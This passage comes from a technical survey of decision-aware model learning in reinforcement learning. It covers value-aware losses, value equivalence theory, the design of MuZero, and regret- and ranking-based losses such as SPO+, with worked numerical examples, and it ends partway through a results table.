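This gradient moves the prediction towards a state with the right value, which may not be close to the real next state. Once the prediction no longer resembles the states in the training data, the slope $\nabla V(\hat{s})$ is arbitrary, and further training may push the prediction anywhere.

The researchers tested the value-aware loss on a pendulum that has to swing upright. They saved a series of value estimates from a separate learning agent and trained models against them, switching to the next estimate every 1,000 training steps. A linear model trained on the value-aware loss stayed stable and had the lowest value error. A small neural network with 16 hidden units fitted the first estimate, then rapidly diverged after the switch. Its predictions had settled on states that the pendulum cannot reach.

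### Weighting errors by the slope of the value function

Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, VaGraM, uses the value estimate only at states in the data. Near a real next state $s'$, a smooth value function is approximately linear:

$$V(\hat{s}) \approx V(s') + \nabla V(s') \cdot (\hat{s} - s')$$

Substituting this into the value-aware loss gives $\big(\nabla V(s') \cdot (\hat{s} - s')\big)^2$. This still allows distant predictions, because errors in different parts of the state can cancel. If the slope is 1 in both of two dimensions, a prediction that is 5 too high in one and 5 too low in the other has zero loss. VaGraM therefore squares each part separately:

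$$\sum_j \left(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s_j}(s')\right)^2 (\hat{s}_j - s'_j)^2$$

In the same example the loss is now 50. Up to a constant factor, this sum is an upper bound on the previous loss, and unless a slope is zero, its only minimum for each transition is the real next state. The method is squared error with larger weights where the value is more sensitive. It closely resembles the decision-relevant prediction error that Wang, Fan and Huang used on the gridworld, except that the weights vary from one transition to the next. It penalizes predicting a wrong state even when that state has the right value, and it assumes that transitions are nearly deterministic.

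VaGraM, mentioned earlier, beat likelihood training only when the network was small or the state contained distracting variables. The main tests used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Likelihood training quickly lost performance when the network was reduced from the standard four layers of 200 units to three or two layers of 64, and with the smallest network the robot could not stay upright even briefly. VaGraM kept nearly all of its original return of about 3,200. The researchers also added irrelevant, hard-to-predict numbers to the state. Five of these made little difference to either method. With 15, VaGraM earned much higher returns than likelihood training, but with 20 neither method could reliably keep the robot upright.

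At 20, the value estimate could no longer separate relevant from irrelevant numbers with the data available. The estimated weights in the gridworld experiment failed for the same reason. VaGraM may also not be the best weighting method. Wei and colleagues report that TOM, which gives more weight to transitions resembling the current policy's, did significantly better in all but one environment.

### Models fitted to policy gradients

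An agent that improves its policy by following a gradient may need more than correct values from its model. In the earlier example with two swapped success probabilities, the model gave the correct value for the policy but a gradient that pointed the wrong way. Wei and colleagues describe two methods from 2020 that fit the model to the gradient.

D'Oro and colleagues' method, GAMPS, learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. It keeps the likelihood objective but gives the transition at step $t$ the weight

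$$\gamma^t \left(\prod_{m=0}^{t} \frac{\pi(a_m \mid s_m)}{\pi_b(a_m \mid s_m)}\right) \sum_{l=0}^{t} \big\|\nabla \log \pi(a_l \mid s_l)\big\|$$

where $\pi_b$ is the policy that gathered the data. The product is large for trajectories that the current policy would be likely to follow. The sum is large if small changes to the policy would noticeably change the probability of its actions so far. On a gridworld, GAMPS estimated policy gradients accurately with a model that saw only the action, not the state. On two simulated robot tasks, it reached higher final returns than ordinary likelihood training.

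Abachi and colleagues' method, PAML, trains a model by directly minimising the distance between the policy gradients in the model and in the real environment. On a simple control problem with linear dynamics, PAML learned more slowly than likelihood training and ended with lower returns, but it did much better when irrelevant dimensions were added. On harder simulated robots, the two methods performed about equally, with or without irrelevant dimensions.

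### A negative report

Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, tested value-aware models in actor-critic agents, which train a policy and a value function together. They found that likelihood training often performed better and needed less computation. They conclude that a value-aware model does not ensure better performance in continuous environments, despite the theoretical guarantees.

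The Hopper results are consistent with this, since value-aware training brought no gain when the network was large enough. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes value-aware research as claiming an empirical advantage that grows with the number of observation dimensions. The Hopper results partly support this claim, but PAML's results on simulated robots do not. The networks and training methods of the time may also have contributed to the early failure, because IterVAML was stable in later experiments with a newer architecture.

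### The extra variance term with stochastic models

*Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) reports those later experiments and also identifies a flaw in the loss. The flaw affects stochastic models, which predict a distribution of next states. Computing the exact expected value under such a model is often impractical, so training uses samples, and sampling changes which model has the lowest loss.

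They analyse a family of losses with two settings, $m$ and $b$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{m,b} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(V(\hat{s}_m) - (\mathcal{B}^b V_{\text{target}})(s_m)\big)^2\Big]$$

Starting from a real state, the model runs for $m$ steps and reaches a sampled state $\hat{s}_m$, while the recorded trajectory reaches the real state $s_m$. The target combines the next $b$ real rewards with the value that $V_{\text{target}}$, a separate copy of the value function, assigns to the state that follows. When $b = 0$ and $m \geq 1$, the loss is that of IterVAML with a single sample. When $m$ and $b$ are both at least 1, it is the loss of MuZero, an algorithm best known for playing board games. When $m = 0$, the model is not used, and the loss is that of ordinary temporal-difference (TD) learning, which fits values directly to real experience.

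Voelcker and colleagues call a loss calibrated if minimising it gives a correct answer whenever one is available. The IterVAML loss fails this test for stochastic models. If training averages $k$ samples from the model, the expected loss is

$$\big(\mathbb{E}_{\hat{P}}[V] - \mathbb{E}_{P}[V]\big)^2 + \frac{1}{k}\mathrm{Var}_{\hat{P}}(V) + \mathrm{Var}_{P}(V)$$

The first term is the intended loss. The last term doesn't depend on the model, but the middle term does, so training can lower the loss by making the model's predictions less random, even if their average value becomes wrong.

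Suppose positions 0 and 10 are the only ones in the cart example, and the model has to learn the probability $p$ of reaching 10. With one sample, the first two terms are

$$(10p - 7)^2 + 100p(1-p) = 49 - 40p$$

The expected loss is lowest at $p = 1$, where it is 9. At the true probability, 0.7, it is 21, so training leads the model to value the action at 10 instead of 7. If the loss uses the average value of four samples from the model, it is lowest at a $p$ of about 0.77, and the model values the action at about 7.7.

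The corrected loss, CVAML, subtracts an estimate of the extra term. The estimate requires at least two samples from the model. In the example, the correction moves the loss's minimum back to $p = 0.7$. The paper's main formula leaves out the factor $1/k$, which the proof in the appendix includes. As printed, the formula is correct for two samples but subtracts too much for more than two.

The MuZero loss has a further problem because it trains the value function as well as the model. Even with a perfect stochastic model, the sampled state and the real one may differ. If the model samples position 0 when the real cart reached 10, training pulls the value of position 0 towards 10. If this were the only way to reach the two positions, the loss would be lowest when both had a value of 7. The agent could not then tell the good outcome from the bad one. Subtracting the variance corrects the average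 value, but not the value of each state.

The paper's table of calibrated cases gives the same results for deterministic and random environments, so it reduces to this:

| | IterVAML ($m \ge 1$, $b = 0$) | MuZero loss ($m \ge 1$, $b \ge 1$) | TD learning ($m = 0$, $b \ge 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic model | Calibrated | Calibrated | Calibrated |
| Stochastic model | Uncalibrated, but the correction fixes it | Uncalibrated for value updates | Calibrated |
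| Can train the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can train the value function | No | Yes, with a deterministic model | Yes |

Voelcker and colleagues recommend training the model with CVAML and the value function with TD learning.

In a random environment, a deterministic model can provably predict a state whose value equals the expected value of the next state. The proof covers single steps and assumes that states form a connected continuum and that the value function is continuous. The expected value lies between the lowest and highest values, so under these assumptions some state must have exactly that value, as position 9 did. If only positions 0 and 10 exist, there is no such state. The proof also doesn't show that training will find the right prediction. Many agents add a loss for predicting the next state, which would pull the model back towards position 7.

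### Experiments with the corrected loss

The first experiments used random problems with 50 states, each leading to 10 possible next states. The models were stochastic and often too simple to represent the true transitions. The agent only had to estimate the value of a fixed policy with known rewards. Across 1,000 problems for each setting, CVAML reliably gave the lowest value error unless the environment was almost deterministic, where the correction to IterVAML made no difference. The uncorrected MuZero loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models started out highly random. The results were similar in a small gridworld where the agent also had to improve its policy, except that the uncorrected MuZero loss did surprisingly well with the simplest models when movement was almost deterministic.

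The researchers then trained neural networks on seven tasks with a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog. Correcting the MuZero loss clearly improved returns on the humanoid tasks. Correcting IterVAML helped less, and neither correction changed the dog results much. IterVAML generally did better than the MuZero loss. Stochastic models beat deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator is deterministic, perhaps because random predictions are harder to exploit. On the humanoid tasks, deterministic models trained with IterVAML did best overall.

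Removing the value-aware loss and training the model only to predict the next compressed state caused complete failure on the humanoid tasks. This is stronger evidence for value-aware training than the early comparisons, although removing the state-prediction loss also caused failure on these tasks. The evidence for the correction is weaker. The correction made IterVAML's predictions more random, as intended, but barely changed the value-aware error. Voelcker and colleagues suspect that most of the gain with the MuZero loss came from better training of the value function.

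### Correct values and correct order

All the losses that compare values penalize errors in an action's value even when the model ranks the actions correctly. If the figures in the earlier three-action example were expected next-state values, the average value-aware loss would be 0.24 for model A and 12.7 for model B. Training would select model A, which puts the best two actions in the wrong order, over model B, which ranks all three correctly.

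The extra requirement is useful because the sizes of values matter at earlier steps, as in the choice between the gamble and the sure route.

A perfect value-aware loss guarantees only that one Bellman update of the current value estimate gives the same result as in the real environment, so the values can still be wrong. In *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) find that the Bellman error, the difference between a value estimate and its own update, is only weakly related to the estimate's distance from the true values. For example, if $\gamma = 0.99$ and every value is 50 too high, the update is 49.5 too high, so the Bellman error is only 0.5. This error leaves the order of the actions unchanged, but other errors can change it. They also prove that, with limited data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the Bellman equation exactly on every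 recorded transition. For instance, if a recorded next state never appears as a starting state, the data do not determine its value, and an arbitrary value there can reverse the order of the actions that lead to it.

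## Value equivalence and the MuZero family

While a value-aware loss scores one model at a time, value equivalence describes the set of all models that would make no error under such a loss. This raises the questions of how large the set is and whether every model in it leads to good decisions. The theory also partly explains the success of MuZero, whose model never has to predict what a game will look like.

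### Models that give the same Bellman updates

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, start from the policies $\Pi$ and the functions $\mathcal{V}$ that an agent will use in planning. Two models are value equivalent for these if

$$\mathcal{B}^\pi v = \hat{\mathcal{B}}^\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi,\; v \in \mathcal{V}$$

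where $\mathcal{B}^\pi$ and $\hat{\mathcal{B}}^\pi$ are the Bellman updates under the two models. Each function $v$ gives every state a number, which need not be the state's true value.

For example, take three states and a single policy. Row $i$ of each matrix holds the probabilities of moving from state $i$ to each of the three states, with the real environment on the left and a model in the middle:

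$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.3 & 0.2 \\ 0.2 & 0.6 & 0.2 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{P} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & 0.7 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \quad v = \begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices give expected next values of 6.5, 5 and 1. If the model also has the right rewards, it is value equivalent to the environment for this policy and this function, even though the agent never leaves the second state in the model and leaves it 40% of the time in the environment.

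A model that matches the environment on the first update may not match it on the second. With no rewards or discounting, the first update turns $v$ into $(6.5, 5, 1)$. The second gives the first state a value of 4.95 in the environment but 5.45 in the model. An agent that plans by repeated updates therefore needs a model that correctly updates every function produced along the way. Grimm and colleagues prove that planning with the model gives the same solution as in the real environment if the model is equivalent for all policies and for a set of functions that the updates never leave.

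### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

Many other models pass the same test. The first row can be any $(t,\; 1.3 - 2t,\; t - 0.3)$ with $t$ between 0.3 and 0.65, since all of these give an expected value of 6.5. Adding a second function, $w = (0, 10, 0)$, rules out every model except the true matrix. The expected value of $w$ from the first state is 3, so the middle probability must be 0.3 and $t$ must be 0.5. The other two rows are determined in the same way.

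Adding $2v + 3$ instead of $w$ would not have excluded any models, because a model that is right about $v$ is also right about $2v + 3$. A new function narrows the set only if it is not a linear combination of the earlier functions and a constant.

Policies narrow it too. If the only policy chooses equally between two actions, the model needs to be right only about their average, so it can swap their success probabilities, as in the earlier gradient example. A second policy that always takes the first action would expose the swap. Grimm and colleagues show that $m$ suitably independent policies and $k$ independent functions leave a set of transition models with a dimension of at most

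$$|\mathcal{S}|\,\big(|\mathcal{S}||\mathcal{A}| - mk\big)$$

where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The example has three states, and its single policy can be treated as a single action. The constant function counts as one of the $k$, because every row has to sum to 1. The bound is then 6 before any other function is added, 3 with $v$, and 0 with $v$ and $w$.

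Only $|\mathcal{A}|$ policies, each always taking a different action, are needed to cover every possible policy. If the functions also cover every possible function, the only equivalent model is the true one, so an agent whose type of model cannot represent the true model has no equivalent model.

### Value equivalence against maximum likelihood

The theory is therefore most useful when the agent needs only some of the functions and cannot model everything. Grimm and colleagues prove that likelihood training can fail to find a value-equivalent model even when the agent can represent one. The cart that stops at position 0 or 10 was an example of this, with squared error instead of likelihood.

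In their experiments, they deliberately limited the models' capacity. They collected data by taking random actions, fitted one model by likelihood and another by value equivalence, computed a policy from each, and ran both policies in the real environment. In Four Rooms, a gridworld, and Catch, a simple game, they limited the rank of the transition matrices, so every state's predictions had to be combinations of a few shared patterns. In cartpole, they put a similar limit on the layers of a neural network. Value equivalence led to better policies than likelihood, most clearly when the limit was tight.

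Some of these tests gave value equivalence an unfair advantage, because the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ were the true value functions of random policies, which a learning agent would not have. But value equivalence was also well ahead when $\mathcal{V}$ contained only functions the agent could produce itself, such as randomly generated neural networks.

### Matching the values of policies instead of single updates

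Choosing the functions is awkward, and choosing too many forces the model back towards the truth. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, remove the choice. They first require agreement only after $k$ updates in a row, not after each one. As $k$ grows, the starting function matters less and less, and in the limit the requirement is simply that the model gives each policy its true value function:

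$$\hat{V}^\pi = V^\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi$$

A model that satisfies this is properly value equivalent for $\Pi$.

Proper value equivalence is a weaker requirement than matching single updates of every function. Suppose an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, and both rooms give a reward of 1 and end the episode whatever the agent does. A model that always predicts the red room gives every policy its true value. It gives the wrong expected value for a function that assigns 10 to the red room and 0 to the blue one, 10 instead of 5. But no policy has that value function, so the error cannot affect planning. More generally, a properly equivalent model can predict anything for a part of the state that never affects value, so there are usually many such models even when $\Pi$ contains every policy.

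All of these models are good enough for optimal planning, because if every policy has the same value in the model as in reality, the best policy in the model is also the best in reality. A Markov decision process always has an optimal deterministic policy, so a model only needs to match the values of the deterministic policies, and the set of models that do this can be even larger. The guarantee fails if even one deterministic policy is left out of the matching, because that policy might be the only optimal one.

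Training does not have to run the model forever to find its value functions. A policy's true value function is the one that its Bellman update leaves unchanged, so the loss can be

$$\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} \big\|V^\pi - \hat{\mathcal{B}}^\pi V^\pi\big\|$$

Each policy is tested only on its own value function, which is why so many more models pass.

In a version of Four Rooms with random movement, Grimm and colleagues trained 120 models from random starting points for each of several values of $k$. The models differed more from each other as $k$ increased. In one properly equivalent model, the agent often moved diagonally, which the real grid does not allow, yet every policy had the right value. When Grimm and colleagues limited the models' rank, matching only deterministic policies led to better plans than matching all policies.

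### Allowing for error

A trained model will rarely satisfy any of these equations exactly. Grimm, Barreto and Singh (2022), in *Approximate Value Equivalence*, allow the updates to differ by up to $\varepsilon$ in any state. Suppose the agent also has an estimate of every policy's value function, none of them off by more than $\varepsilon_V$, and uses these estimates as the functions. The policy $\hat{\pi}$ that is optimal in the model then satisfies

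$$\big\|V^* - V^{\hat{\pi}}\big\| \le \frac{2\,(\varepsilon + 2\gamma^k \varepsilon_V)}{1 - \gamma^k}$$

The factor of 2 has the same origin as in the earlier limit on regret, $2e$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, exact value functions and an error of 0.01 in single updates, the loss is at most 2, compared with a maximum return of 100 when rewards are at most 1. If the error is still only 0.01 after five updates, the loss is at most 0.41, though errors usually grow with more updates.

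A more general version of the bound covers any set of functions and adds a penalty if some policy's value function is far from anything the set can represent. Adding functions reduces this penalty, but a small model then fits each one less accurately. Grimm and colleagues tested the trade-off in Four Rooms with models of different ranks and between 1 and 19 random functions. Some low-rank models gave better planning results when trained on fewer functions.

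### How MuZero works

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and shogi, needs the rules of the game to search through future moves. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, introduced MuZero, which replaces the rules with three learned functions:

$$s^0 = h(o_1, \dots, o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k)$$

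The encoder $h$ turns recent observations into a latent state, an array of numbers with no fixed meaning. For Atari games, the input is the last 32 frames and the actions that led to them. The transition function $g$ takes a latent state and a possible action, and predicts a reward and the next latent state. The function $f$ takes any latent state and predicts a policy $p$, which gives each action a probability, and a value $v$.

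Before each move, MuZero uses these functions in a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of imagined futures from $s^0$. Each simulation starts at the root and repeatedly takes the action with the highest

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + c\,p(a \mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

$N$ counts how often the search has tried each action, and $c$ changes very slowly during the search. $\bar{Q}$ is the average return after taking the action, rescaled so that the lowest value in the tree is 0 and the highest is 1. The second term favours actions to which the predicted policy gives high probability and which the search has rarely tried. When the simulation reaches a new position, MuZero calls $g$ and $f$ once, adds the position to the tree, and uses the predicted rewards and value to update the averages along the path. After 800 simulations in board games, or 50 in Atari, MuZero chooses each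 move with a probability that depends on how often the search tried it.

For training, MuZero takes a recorded stretch of play, encodes the start of it, and applies $g$ for $K = 5$ steps using the actions that it really took. Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, the loss is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\ell^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + \ell^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k)\Big] + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell^r(u_{t+k}, r^k)$$

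The value target $z$ is the final result in board games, and in Atari it is the next ten real rewards plus the search's estimate of what follows. The policy target $\pi$ is the share of simulations that the search gave to each action, and $u$ is the real reward. This loss trains all three functions together.

MuZero's loss has no term for matching the predicted latent state $s^k$ to the encoding of what the agent saw $k$ steps later, and no term for reconstructing the screen or board. Inside the search tree, MuZero also isn't given the rules for which moves are legal or when a game is over. It learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur, and to keep predicting the same result after a game has ended.

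MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength in all three board games and beat R2D2, the best earlier agent, in 42 of 57 Atari games. In Go, it played as well as a search that used the true rules, even when both searched for 10 seconds per move, a hundred times longer than in training. In Atari, longer searches helped much less, and the benefit levelled off at around 100 simulations.

### Which parts of MuZero the theory covers

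Grimm and colleagues (2021) prove that a constant multiple of a simplified MuZero loss is at least as large as the squared loss for proper value equivalence. Reducing MuZero's loss therefore limits how far its model can be from proper value equivalence. The proof leaves out the policy loss, uses squared errors where MuZero uses a different loss for Atari, treats the search's value estimates as equal to the network's, and assumes that the largest value error is not too many times the average one.

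The constant is also large, at least about 4,800 with MuZero's Atari settings ($\gamma = 0.997$, $K = 5$ and targets with ten real rewards). An average loss of 0.01 then guarantees only that the model's five-step update of the policy's values has a root-mean-square error below about 7.

A more serious limitation is that the result covers only the policy that MuZero is currently following, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires it to hold for every deterministic policy. The tree search considers actions that the current policy would rarely take, and the proof doesn't show that the model values those actions correctly. The theory also takes the state as given, while MuZero has to learn its encoder. A small loss is also a less reliable sign of a good model when the model is stochastic, because the MuZero loss is uncalibrated for such models.

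The policy loss may make up for some of this. Grimm and colleagues note in the 2020 paper that each action's predicted probability is a function of the state, so a model that predicts these probabilities several steps ahead has to be right about more functions than the value alone. They suggest that this variety may explain why MuZero outperformed earlier value-equivalent agents.

The 2021 paper also tests a direct remedy. The researchers stored MuZero's past policies with their value functions and added a loss that trained the model to value those policies correctly too. This improved the median score across the 57 Atari games by a small but significant amount. Unlike the version tested, standard MuZero trains on stored games from its earlier policies, which may already give it part of this benefit.

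### What MuZero's model learns

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tests how far the model's accuracy extends beyond the current policy. The researchers trained 30 agents on cartpole, 30 on a lunar landing task and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the reward each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence earned.

For the agent's own policy, the predictions were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew steadily up to the 5 or 10 steps used in training. So the models were not fully value equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. The researchers also tested the models on every possible sequence of four actions, or eight on cartpole, from sampled states. The less likely the agent was to choose a sequence, the larger the model's error. On cartpole and lunar landing, models from early in training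 also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, and a model with such errors is of little help in finding better policies.

A model can make large value errors and still rank the options correctly, so He and colleagues also tested decisions. They ran the tree search without the predicted policy, so that it initially favoured no action, and replaced the value network with longer imagined sequences. This search worked to some extent on cartpole, though much worse than with the true dynamics, and failed completely on lunar landing and Breakout. When they restored the predicted policy, planning beat that policy alone on cartpole and lunar landing, but not on Breakout.

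They conclude that the predicted policy saves time and also keeps the search close to actions that the model can evaluate. On cartpole, the search did make smaller value errors with it. But the test is harder on the model than normal play. MuZero usually relies on its value network after a few steps, while the lunar landing searches went up to 128 steps ahead with a model trained on 10. The failure shows that the model is a poor simulator by itself, but not that the complete agent plans badly.

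To examine MuZero's latent states, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder that reconstructs the board or screen from each latent state. They used 9-by-9 Go, Gomoku (five in a row) and three Atari games. The decoder made no consistent difference to playing strength. However, it meant that these latent states were trained partly to describe the board or screen, whereas ordinary MuZero's are not.

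The decoded boards remained accurate for a few simulated moves and then blurred. In Atari, the decoded pictures were least accurate for small moving objects such as the ball, and they became much worse beyond the five steps used in training. In one Gomoku search, the model simulated White completing five in a row after Black had already won, but its value estimate still favoured Black. Across 500 games, the values remained accurate for about ten simulated moves after the game ended, even though the decoded boards were no longer accurate.

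Guei and colleagues attribute MuZero's strength partly to averaging value estimates. In Go, the estimates at successive imagined steps were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so the average over 15 or 30 steps was much more accurate than a single estimate. In Pong, the errors were in the same direction, so averaging did not reduce them. That may matter less than it seems, because an error shared by all the options does not change their order. More simulations improved play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, play got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations.

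### Adding state prediction back

Several later methods constrain the latent states instead of letting them be anything. Murphy describes EfficientZero, which adds a loss for the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real next observation. The model can learn from this loss while its value estimates are still poor.

Yue, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Value-Consistent Representation Learning for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, combine a value loss with a state-prediction loss in agents that do not search. Their model predicts a few steps ahead, and the main new loss compares the action values computed from the predicted state with those computed from the real one. For the action the agent took, the target also includes the rewards that followed. They keep the state-prediction loss to stabilise early training, when the values are still unreliable.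 A similar agent trained only to predict latent states produced action values that were consistently wrong on predicted states. Adding the value loss reduced those errors and raised scores when data were scarce.

Theorists are also studying simpler settings where they can prove that MuZero's approach works. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) analyses latent models learned in MuZero's style for systems with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic costs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a related 2020 result by Ayoub and colleagues. Their method fits a model to value targets and, under standard assumptions, limits total regret about as well as the best comparable methods.

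### A model with every value doubled

Value equivalence for all deterministic policies is sufficient for ranking them correctly, but it is not necessary. Suppose a model has exactly the right transitions but predicts twice the true reward at every step. Every policy's value then doubles as well:

$$\hat{V}^\pi = 2V^\pi \quad \text{for all } \pi$$

The model ranks all policies, plans and actions in their true order, but it is not value equivalent, except in the trivial case where there are no rewards.

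In the earlier example with true values of 10, 9 and 2, the doubled model gives 20, 18 and 4. It ranks the actions correctly even though its summed squared error is 185, against 0.72 for model A, which chose the wrong action. Unlike model B, it also ranks the gamble correctly, valuing it at 17.6 and the sure route at 18, because doubling every outcome doubles every average. If the best policy is truly worth 100, the doubled model is off by 100, so a bound based on value error allows a loss of up to 200, although the actual loss is zero.

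If every predicted reward and value doubled, MuZero's search would still visit the same positions and choose the same moves, because the lowest and highest values in the tree would also double and the rescaled $\bar{Q}$ would stay the same. The policy loss would not change, but the reward and value losses would penalise the model heavily for errors that have no effect on play.

The model has to double the rewards and the values together. Suppose one action pays 3 now and leads to a state worth 5, while another pays nothing and leads to a state worth 7. The first is better, with a total of 8 against 7. If the model doubles only the values of the states, the totals become 13 and 14, and the agent chooses the second. An agent that combines real rewards with a model's value estimates can make this mistake. Like model B, the doubled model fails when the agent has to give up 11 to act.

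## Training on rankings or on the cost of wrong choices

A model that predicts every reward and value to be twice its true size always chooses correctly, yet MuZero's training would still penalise its predictions. Training can instead penalise regret, which is how much worse the chosen option is than the best one, or penalise ranking options in the wrong order. Both are difficult because they require knowing how the rejected options would have turned out.

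### Regret as a training loss

The simplest case is a one-off problem, such as choosing a route through a city. In decision-focused learning, a model predicts the costs in an optimisation problem, a solver finds the cheapest solution under those predictions, and training penalises the true cost of that solution above the minimum. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, write $c$ for the true costs (here, the travel time on each road) and $\hat{c}$ for the predicted ones. A solution $w$ has a 1 for each road on the route and a 0 for every other road, so it costs $c^\top w$. If $w^*(c)$ is the cheapest solution under $c$, then

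$$\mathrm{Regret}(\hat{c}, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat{c}) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Their smallest example has two roads and 20 records of how long each took at different values of a single feature. The travel times follow curves, but the model can fit only a straight line to each road. Least squares puts both lines close to the data, but they cross in the wrong place, so the model picks the slower road over part of the range. Minimising regret gives lines that fit the data poorly but cross where the real times do, so the model picks the faster road in all 20 cases.

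Gradient descent cannot minimise regret directly. Suppose two roads take 4 and 5 minutes, and the model predicts 6 and 5. It picks the second road, with a regret of 1 minute. Lowering the first prediction to 5.9 changes neither the choice nor the regret, so the gradient is zero. When the first prediction falls below 5, the regret drops abruptly to 0, and the gradient is zero again.

Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore replace regret with a convex upper bound, a loss with no misleading local minima in the predicted costs. Write $z(c)$ for the lowest possible cost under $c$. For any number $\alpha$, regret equals the largest value of $(c - \alpha\hat{c})^\top w$ among the solutions that are cheapest under $\hat{c}$, plus $\alpha z(\hat{c}) - z(c)$. (If several solutions tie, this assumes that the solver picks the worst.) They extend the maximum to all feasible solutions, fix $\alpha$ at 2, and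 replace $z(\hat{c})$ with the predicted cost of the truly best solution. None of these steps can take the result below the regret. The resulting loss is SPO+:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{w}\,(c - 2\hat{c})^\top w + 2\hat{c}^\top w^*(c) - z(c)$$

If the agent simply picks one option from a list, and option 1 is truly the cheapest, this becomes

$$\max_j \big[(c_j - c_1) - 2(\hat{c}_j - \hat{c}_1)\big]$$

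The SPO+ loss is zero once the model predicts that every alternative is worse than the best option by at least half the true margin. In the example with two roads, the loss is 3, and it falls steadily as the first prediction drops or the second rises. If we treat the values for the earlier models A and B as negative costs, SPO+ is 1.4 for A and 0 for B. It is therefore lower for B, which ranks the three actions correctly, whereas the value-aware loss was lower for A.

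With unlimited data and a free choice of prediction function, minimising SPO+ also minimises expected regret if the costs have a continuous distribution that is symmetric about its mean. *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method* (Liu and Grigas, 2021) adds bounds on the regret that remains when the loss is only close to its minimum. Without symmetry, minimising SPO+ can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the first of two roads is 1 minute faster on 80% of days and 5 minutes slower on the rest, and nothing predicts which kind of day it will be. The first road is 0.2 minutes slower on average. Minimising squared error gives exactly that prediction, so the second road is correctly chosen. Minimising SPO+ gives a prediction that the first road is half a minute faster, so the first road is wrongly chosen.

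### Ranking a pool of solutions

Computing the SPO+ gradient requires a solver call for every training example, which is slow for hard problems. Mandi, Bucarey and colleagues (2022), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, avoid most of these calls by keeping a pool of feasible solutions and training the model to rank them. The pool starts with the true best solution of each training example. During training, they run the solver on only a random share of the predictions and add the resulting solutions to the pool.

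Write $f(w, c)$ for the cost of solution $w$ under $c$. They test four losses, given here without their averaging factors:

- The pointwise loss compares predicted and true costs one solution at a time: $\sum_w \big(f(w,\hat{c}) - f(w,c)\big)^2$.
- The pairwise loss takes pairs in which $p$ is truly cheaper than $q$, and penalises the model unless it puts $p$ ahead by a margin $\nu$: $\sum_{(p,q)} \max\big(0,\; \nu + f(p,\hat{c}) - f(q,\hat{c})\big)$.
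- The pairwise-difference loss is the squared error in the predicted difference between $p$ and $q$.
- The listwise loss turns the costs into probabilities with a softmax, so that cheaper solutions get more weight, and takes the cross-entropy between the true and predicted probabilities: $-\sum_w p_\tau(w \mid c)\log p_\tau(w \mid \hat{c})$.

To limit the number of pairs, they compare only the best solution in the pool with each of the others.

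In their worked example, a solution may include either, both or neither of two items, whose true costs are $[2, -5]$. The best solution is to take only the second item, at a cost of −5. One model predicts $[-1, 1]$ and so takes only the first item. Another predicts $[5, -11]$ and chooses correctly. The table adds the listwise loss, SPO+ and regret to their calculation, with $\nu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$:

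| | Prediction $[-1, 1]$ | Prediction $[5, -11]$ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 45 | 45 |
| Pointwise loss | 54 | 54 |
| Pairwise-difference loss | 126 | 126 |
| Pairwise loss | 4 | 0 |
| Listwise loss | 2.50 | 0.68 |
| SPO+ | 11 | 0 |
| Regret | 7 | 0 |

(The paper gives 94 for both pairwise-difference losses, but the squares it lists add up to 126.) The first three losses give both predictions the same score, because they penalise an error that widens a gap in the same way as one that reverses it. The listwise loss still penalises the second prediction slightly for exaggerating, since a perfect prediction would score 0.41. The pairwise loss needs a positive margin in practice, because with $\nu = 0$ a model could also reach zero loss by predicting zero cost for everything.

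Mandi and colleagues compared the losses on three kinds of problem. The first was finding the shortest path across a grid, where the true costs are a polynomial of the features but the model is linear, so a higher degree means a worse fit. The others were scheduling tasks around energy prices and matching scientific papers that cite each other. The table gives average regret as a percentage of the best possible result, over ten runs:

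| | Squared error | Pointwise | Pairwise | Pairwise difference | Listwise | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path, degree 1 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 16.4 | 16.0 | 15.6 | 15.5 |
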